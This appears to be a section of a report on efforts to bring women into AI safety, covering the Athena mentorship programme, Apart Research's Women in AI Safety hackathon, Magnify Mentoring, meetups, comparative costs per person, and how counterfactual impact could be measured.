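Claire Short, a former MATS fellow, announced Athena in November 2023. The programme was for women and people of other marginalised genders who had some research or technical industry experience and either wanted to move into alignment research or had recently started in it. Applicants answered questions online, then spoke to Short and another AI safety researcher, and sometimes to a possible mentor.

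The first round ran in early 2024. Fellows spent a week together in Oxford, with financial aid for those who could not afford the journey, and then worked remotely for two months under an established researcher. In its first funding request, Athena planned weekly one-hour meetings with mentors, weekly research talks, and help afterwards with joining a research group. On its mentor form, Athena asks mentors to talk with their fellow every one or two weeks, advise on research questions and methods, and introduce them to other researchers where useful.

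A Lightspeed grant covered part of the sum Short wanted. She raised another $20,000 through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, to bring more people to Oxford and pay those who had worked on the programme. The size of the Lightspeed grant is not public, so the programme's full cost is unknown.

Athena had 12 mentors, 13 fellows and two "retreat fellows", and more than 25 people attended its Oxford week, including visiting speakers. The group of fellows was small, but few women enter the field by other routes either. In winter 2024–25, only 14 of the women who applied to MATS met its mentors' standards.

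#### Later rounds

After the first round, Short wrote that many people who wanted to apply had asked her to run another. She proposed a second round for January or February 2025, with a retreat in the UK or elsewhere in Europe, and widened the subject to include governance. She had no funding when she posted the proposal. Manifund later reopened the project to donors at the request of Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, and the project raised $8,000, less than half of what the first round had raised on Manifund.

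There is no sign that a round took place in early 2025. Athena advertised one for that autumn. The listing, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, describes ten weeks of remote mentorship with a one-week retreat and gives a deadline of 25 August 2025. Athena's website for the programme, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, gives dates of 14 October to 22 December with no year, but they fit that round. Fellows had to commit at least 20 hours a week, which is feasible alongside a part-time job but difficult alongside a full-time one.

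Athena has not said publicly how many fellows it had in autumn 2025 or what they did next, and it does not seem to have advertised a round for 2026.

#### What the first round achieved

In her proposal for the second round, Short wrote that past participants had gone on to MATS and other AI safety programmes, but she did not say how many. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, asked on Manifund what evidence she had that the first round had gone well. He wanted to know its counterfactual value, meaning what participants had done that they would not have done without it. He pointed out that a fellow who went on to MATS might have got in without Athena.

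Short replied that Athena had surveyed participants before, during and after the programme, and that the feedback was positive overall. She had not asked directly about counterfactual value and was not sure that asking was the best way to measure it. The closest survey question was whether Athena would offer advantages or methods for entering the field that participants could not find elsewhere. Ten of the 12 respondents said yes, one said the programme was good but so were other AI fellowships, and one said "to some extent".

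These answers show that most respondents valued something particular to Athena. They leave Nanda's question open, because a fellow can find Athena unique and still have been on her way into the field. Conversely, the respondent who thought other fellowships were just as good may not have had an offer from any of them. The survey question was also about what Athena "will" offer, so some of the answers may have been expectations.

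Short had reason to doubt the answers to a direct question, since people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. She could have asked about facts instead. If a fellow had turned down a MATS offer in favour of Athena, then Athena probably added little to her chances of a career in AI safety. It may have added a lot for a fellow who had never heard of MATS or had applied three times without success.

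The testimonials on Athena's website offer limited evidence of the programme's effect. One 2024 fellow felt much more confident about applying for jobs. Another was pleased to see people entering AI safety from outside EA, and people without EA contacts are less likely to have found another way in. A mentor, Adrià Alonso, wrote that Athena brings in competent researchers "that otherwise may not have" entered the field. Alonso had seen the fellows' work, but Athena chose which testimonials to display.

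Short told Nanda that a retrospective was being prepared and that she would share it with interested funders. The retrospective does not seem to be public.

#### Setting the measures in advance

The disagreement over evidence began before the programme started. Short had written on the EA Forum that they would have to wait for the results to show whether Athena was a success or "a learning experience". One commenter asked if she would like to register beforehand what would count as success or failure, for example with markets on Manifold, where users bet on predictions. The anonymous critic of claims about hiring bias thought that nonprofits in general should commit to certain outcomes in advance. Short does not appear to have set any such outcomes for Athena.

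Setting a target in advance is useful even if nobody bets on the result. Without one, an organiser can treat almost any outcome as a success, claiming to have launched three careers if three fellows join MATS, or to have built a community if none do. Short could have privately written down how many fellows she expected to have paid AI safety work a year later, and what number would make her change the programme. Her other aim, to make qualified women feel more welcome, would have needed a separate measure, such as the same survey question asked before the programme and a year after it.

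#### What a better test would need

Even a programme that meets its targets may have changed nothing if its participants would have done equally well without it. To find out, Short would need to follow similar people who did not attend. The most convenient comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed a place. They wanted the same training, passed most of the same selection process, and were free to go to MATS or anywhere else, which is the alternative Nanda had in mind.

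The comparison would still favour Athena somewhat, because interviewers presumably picked the people they thought strongest. A lottery among applicants who were good enough would remove that advantage. Some organisers would dislike sometimes having to reject the person they preferred, though they may be guessing anyway when two candidates are nearly equal.

The follow-up should come after a year or more. A fellow who joins another training programme four months later is still a trainee, and Athena also hoped to keep women in the field, which takes longer to observe. MATS surveyed and interviewed the 36 scholars from its 2024 spring extension about five months after it ended, and found that 75% had published results in some form. None of the women's programmes has reported as much, but a publication rate, like a job count, needs a comparison group.

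A single round of Athena is too small for such a test. If 4 of 13 near-miss applicants had AI safety jobs a year later, at least 10 of the 13 fellows would need such jobs before chance became an unlikely explanation. Few training programmes have an effect that large. If Athena raised the proportion with jobs from 30% to 50%, which would be impressive, a study would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Reaching 93 fellows would take about seven rounds of 13, and Athena has advertised two rounds in three years.

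### The Women in AI Safety hackathon

From 7 to 10 March 2025, around International Women's Day, Apart Research ran a hackathon called Women in AI Safety. Apart trains AI safety researchers and uses weekend hackathons, where teams try to build or investigate something in a few days, to find people for its longer programmes. Its partners for the event were BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Women Who Do Data, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety Research*. Men could enter, but the organisers particularly encouraged women and underrepresented groups. Entrants didn't need experience of AI safety.

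Teams chose one of three tracks. The interpretability company Goodfire sponsored a track on mechanistic interpretability, and BlueDot sponsored one on public education. The third, on social sciences, covered machine psychology and AI's effects on society. AISIG's *Hackathon*, the notice for a site in Groningen, suggested projects such as tools to visualise a model's internal parts, games that teach AI safety, and a mentorship platform for newcomers. The best team in each track won $600, and 42AI's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* also promised participants $400 in cloud computing credits.

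More than 350 people took part worldwide, some online and some at local events. Women in Tech Dubai held one of these, the *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*, and 42AI, a student association at the 42 coding school, hosted another in Paris. The Paris event page records 45 attendees. Five teams there, totalling 15 people, submitted work, and 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* lists their subjects: bias in software that screens CVs, a control system for medical chatbots, the identification of AI-generated content, behavioural nudges in policymaking, and how much of a neural network a set of tests exercises. Only the last was labelled as mechanistic interpretability. Most of the participants were attempting a research paper for the first time.

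The organisers do not appear to have published the share of women among the 350, so it is unclear whether the event was any less male than the field. There is also no count of participants who went on to work in AI safety, but Apart's overall record allows a rough estimate. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) reports more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 105 fellows in Apart's longer programme, and 30 placements at organisations. That is about six placements per 1,000 participants, or about two for an event of 350.

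The figure of two could be too low, because Apart had collected little data on people at local sites, and organisers in Paris and elsewhere had told it of several career changes. It could also be too high, because this event was aimed at beginners, and the placements include people who had months of further support. JaimeRV says the low rate is deliberate, because Apart lets many people in and supports only the most promising. Apart could presumably check whether women and men progress through these stages at the same rate, but it has released no figures by gender.

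The format lets women whose family duties keep them from longer courses try AI safety research over a weekend, from home, without leaving a job.

### Mentorship in forecasting and in EA

A similar mentorship programme preceded Athena. In June 2023, Epoch AI (2023) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which both study how to predict AI's development, invited women, non-binary people and transgender people of all genders to apply for a programme in AI forecasting. Applicants had to be over 21 but needed no experience. From 3 July to 1 September, participants were to work in pairs under one of six mentors on original research, such as estimating how much computing power large AI companies have.

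The programme was free and remote, and asked for at least ten hours a week. Participants could request a $1,000 stipend, or about $11 an hour for ten hours a week over the nine weeks. Maria de la Lama also advertised it on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, which could reach women who had never visited the EA Forum (*Do you want to skill up in forecasting AI development?*, 2023). Neither organisation seems to have published how many people took part, what they produced or where they went next, and there is no sign of a second round.

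Magnify Mentoring is older and much larger, but covers every career that EA recommends. It began in 2019 as WANBAM, for women, non-binary people and trans people of any gender. Its founders cited the 2019 EA Survey, in which women were twice as likely as men to name a lack of diversity or welcomingness as a barrier to getting more involved. Volunteers mentor each person about once a month for six months. The organisation also runs training on subjects such as negotiation and refers candidates to EA employers who want more varied applicants.

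In September 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $320,000 for Magnify over two years, according to Longterm Wiki. *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025) reports that the programme had 203 mentees in 51 countries and 210 mentors in 2024–25. Mentees who answered a survey reported 24 changes of career plan and 10 "accelerations", presumably cases where people moved faster along a path they had already chosen. Mentees' willingness to recommend the programme averaged 8.87 out of 10 across all rounds.

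Magnify has asked about changed plans, which are a better guide to counterfactual value than satisfaction. But the summary omits how many people answered and how many of the 24 moved towards AI safety. The satisfaction scores are even less informative, because WANBAM scored between 8.8 and 9.3 in each of its first three rounds, which left little room for a better round to stand out. The admission rules have also varied. The round that closed in July 2025 was for underrepresented groups of all genders, with a focus on poorer countries, low-income households and ethnic minorities, while the round that closed in March 2026 was again for women, non-binary and trans people.

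### Meetups and networks

Ongoing groups require less commitment from their members than mentorship does. They mostly help members meet other women in the field, which matters to someone who is often the only woman in the room.

Women in AI Safety London held its first meeting, the *Women in AI Safety London Meetup*, on 7 August 2024 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers. Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, spoke at the event. The third meeting, in February 2025, had 37 attendees and included a talk on AI governance. The group has since run "speed-friending" evenings with BlueDot Impact, at which women change partners every few minutes. Registration for one of these, *WAIS: Speed Friending!*, was open in March 2026. BlueDot has also hosted a career-change workshop for women and marginalised genders, led by Successif, a career service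 for mid-career and senior professionals of any gender.

Women in Safety and Ethics (WISE) covers a wider field. It began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and soon had more than 200 members and chapters in Paris, London and Washington, according to its announcement of the Washington chapter. One London meetup drew 51 people, and another in January 2026 drew 32. WISE planned a meetup in New Delhi for April 2026, and an earlier gathering there had attracted consultants to India's technology ministry.

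WISE also co-sponsored a *Women in AI Ethics and Safety Happy Hour* in San Francisco that 157 people attended. The company Duco planned a similar evening, TSPA's *Women in AI Policy & Safety Happy Hour*, in Seattle for June 2026.

These numbers show that women want to meet each other, at least in a few large cities. Attendance is a poor guide to the field's gender balance because the groups welcome students, curious people, and AI ethics specialists who would not describe their work as AI safety. No group has reported whether its members found jobs through it or stayed in the field longer.

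### Women-only programmes and changes to general ones

Funders who want more women in AI safety could pay for more programmes like these or for changes to programmes that admit everyone. The known costs differ enormously:

| Programme | Money | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena, first round | $20,000 plus an unknown grant | 13 fellows | More than $1,500 |
| Magnify Mentoring, one year | About $160,000 from its main known grant | 203 mentees | About $800 |
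| Hackathon, at Apart's usual cost | About $12,500 | 350 participants | About $36 |
| Apart's fellowship, open to all | Not applicable | One fellow | About $5,000 |

A programme's value for money depends on how many careers it causes, as well as its cost per person. If the hackathon led to two careers in AI safety, each would have cost about $6,000, excluding the further training. Counting only its Manifund money, Athena would have needed to cause three or four careers that would not otherwise have happened to do as well. The known evidence does not establish how many it caused, and the number could be zero or much higher than four.

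The main resource Athena uses may be its mentors' time. If its 12 mentors would otherwise have supervised fellows at MATS, Athena only moved places from an open competition to one for women and other marginalised genders, but if they would not have mentored anyone, it created new places. Short could ask the mentors what they would have done otherwise.

Any fellowship can widen its outreach without a separate programme, for example by posting to Women in Machine Learning, as de la Lama did, or by recruiting beyond computer science. One commenter on the Athena announcement pointed to PIBBSS, whose fellows come from a wider range of disciplines than those of most fellowships. A small improvement in a large programme can also add more women than a small programme does. The number of women who met the bar at MATS rose by 18 between summer 2025 and summer 2026, which is more than the number who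 took part in Athena's first round. The rise was largely because more women applied. Nobody has shown why they did, though men's applications rose too.

Outreach is also easier to test than mentorship, because a large fellowship has far more applicants than fellows. The fellowship could show people one of two advertisements at random and compare who applies. With about 360 applicants from each version, the test would have a good chance of detecting a rise in women's share of applicants from 31% to 41%. It would not measure whether applicants were qualified or stayed.

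More female mentors might help both women who apply and women who stay. The woman with five years in the field, who described how senior men had tried to date her, thought that more accessible senior women would make such problems less common. But only one in 13 MATS mentors was a woman in early 2024, so a programme that used only female mentors would rely heavily on very few people. Athena sought experienced researchers of any gender, which made mentors easier to find but did less to introduce newcomers to senior women.

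Rules of conduct could apply to the men whom a women's programme leaves out. To cover her case, a ban on relationships between mentors and the people they supervise would also have to include people who ask for mentorship, because the men approached her before they had agreed to mentor her. Formal matching, which both Athena and MATS use, may help more, since newcomers no longer have to approach senior researchers one by one. However, a fellowship's rules may not apply once its fellows return to the wider field.

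Some organisers combine the two approaches. The Alan Turing Institute invited researchers of all genders to its workshop on 3 November 2026 but reserved one session of short talks for women, according to C2D3's *Women in AI Security Workshop 2026*. Speakers could present unfinished work for up to 15 minutes, with no questions afterwards. This spares nervous newcomers from being questioned in public, but they also miss criticism that might improve their work.
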